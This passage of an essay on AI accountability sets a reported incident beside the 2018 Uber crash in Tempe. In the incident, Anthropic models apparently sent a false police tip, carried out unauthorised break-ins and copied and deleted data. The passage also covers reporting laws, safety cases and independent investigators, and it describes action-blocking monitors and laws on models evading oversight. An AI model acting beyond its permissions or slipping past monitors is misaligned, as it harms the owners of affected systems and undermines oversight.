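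The first three questions in the table matter to the police as well as to engineers. A department that asks for assurance that no model will send another false tip is asking the developer to understand and correct the behaviour. If Anthropic had only apologised or turned off internet access, the same tendency could have reappeared when a customer used the model. Technical research therefore still matters, but Anthropic could answer the other five questions today, or someone could compel it to, without any progress in interpretability.

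### The crash in Tempe

A fatal car crash eight years earlier shows what can happen when investigators do get a nearly complete technical account. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

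| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified it as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified it as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
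| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle fully in the lane, too close to steer around, and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, began to slow down and sounded an alarm |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected Herzberg, about 110 metres away. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. They had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and they relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle real emergencies. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

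This is a better technical explanation than anyone has of Mythos 5, but people still disagreed about who was responsible. The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. A county prosecutor had already found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

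### The nearest human

Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators had to take over from complicated automation at a critical moment, with confusing information.

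Vasquez only partly fits the description. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so the court punished someone who could probably have done something. But people monitor a machine poorly when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. The timeline shows that the designers relied on a human to make up for the software's limits, but not how much of the blame should move from the driver to them.

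No person was directly controlling Claude during the incidents. The closest candidate for blame was the contractor whose environment was misconfigured. Anthropic calls that error the proximate cause, but also says its own models should have behaved properly when other safeguards failed. Claude could also be blamed. Calling it reckless is a useful way to describe its behaviour, but Claude can't pay compensation or lose its job, so the description shouldn't replace asking who trained and tested it. Philadelphia's police addressed their demand to "technology companies".

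Ordinary use could easily put a person back in the operator's role. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which a second model checks proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, it asks the user whether to approve the action. This is a sensible safeguard, but a user who clicks "approve" after hours of paying little attention would be in much the same position as Vasquez.

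### Who has to be told

Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving. Developers of general AI models now have reporting duties too, but the thresholds are high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an authority that can respond.

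The definition mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or that involve a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases such a risk. The false tip clearly doesn't meet this definition. The four break-ins probably don't either, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The company therefore seems to have disclosed more than this law required. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it was not due to take effect until January 2027.

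The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement for high-risk systems did not affect it. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer might argue that copying users' data and deleting records meets this definition, but it would be much harder to argue this about one tip in a spam folder.

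These laws mostly require reports to a regulator, not to the people affected. If the tip had met California's threshold, Anthropic would have had to inform the emergency office in Sacramento, but the law would not have given the Philadelphia police a general right to hear from the company. It would have helped the police if developers had to tell a system's owner within a few days of discovering that their model had acted on the system without permission. Owners may have to report a break-in themselves, but they can't do so until they know about it. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it.

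A very low reporting threshold would also cause problems. Models carry out enormous numbers of actions, and a regulator that received a report about every form submitted by mistake might overlook the serious cases. This is a reason to report only serious cases to the regulator, while still telling the website's owner directly about minor ones.

### Published assessments and safety cases

Some of the practices that make developers accountable to others are voluntary, or began that way. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, though in one survey fewer than a third of ordinary users had heard of system cards. It now also promises regular incident reports, with set criteria for what it reports and when. Journalists and competitors read such documents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's July review, which suggests that one company's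 report can lead another to look for the same problem.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. A reviewer can ask beforehand for evidence that a test is isolated from the internet, instead of asking after an accident why the company thought it was.

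Other industries have used the method for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases to a regulator, which has to accept them before the installation can operate. A developer that judges its own safety case has a useful discipline, but it is not accountable to a forum in Bovens's sense unless someone outside can question and reject the case.

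Even a required safety case can be bad. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had one when it exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case for Irregular's exercises might have failed in the same way if it had simply repeated the claim in the model's instructions that there was no internet access.

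### Who should investigate

The case for letting developers investigate themselves is strong. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts, many of them confidential, and rerun its unreleased models from any point. It published a first report a week after starting its review. Its staff knew which training exercises they had removed, which an outsider might not have thought to ask about. A company that expects punishment for every admission may look less hard for problems. Anthropic, by contrast, criticised its own first explanation and released the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

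However, speed contributed to the mistake in the first explanation, and the first search missed an incident despite the access. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence and could not check all their judgements by hand. It also decided which cases were severe and which had minimal impact, and the police in Philadelphia might have ranked them differently. Even if everyone at Anthropic was entirely honest, readers can assess only what the company published, without knowing what it left out.

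Outside bodies have begun to supply some of the missing information. Digital Trends reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 of its own test runs. It traced 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model. Because the institute tests several companies' models, it can make comparisons that no single developer could. But it had deliberately provided internet access for these tests, so it was also reporting on itself.

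Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to any extension. METR has much more access than Northpointe gave Eric Loomis's lawyers. But Anthropic granted that access voluntarily, by contract, and METR can't compel a former employee or a contractor to testify.

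The NTSB shows one way to combine a developer's knowledge with outside scrutiny. It lets the companies involved in an accident supply experts and help establish the facts, because they know their own equipment, but it excludes them from the analysis and writes the conclusions itself. It can also issue subpoenas. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Anthropic's researchers would rerun their models, while outsiders would choose the questions, check samples of the evidence and ask who had known about the Philadelphia tip, and when. Such a body would still not settle who should pay or be punished. The NTSB cannot impose penalties, and in the Tempe case prosecutors took on that role and charged only the driver.
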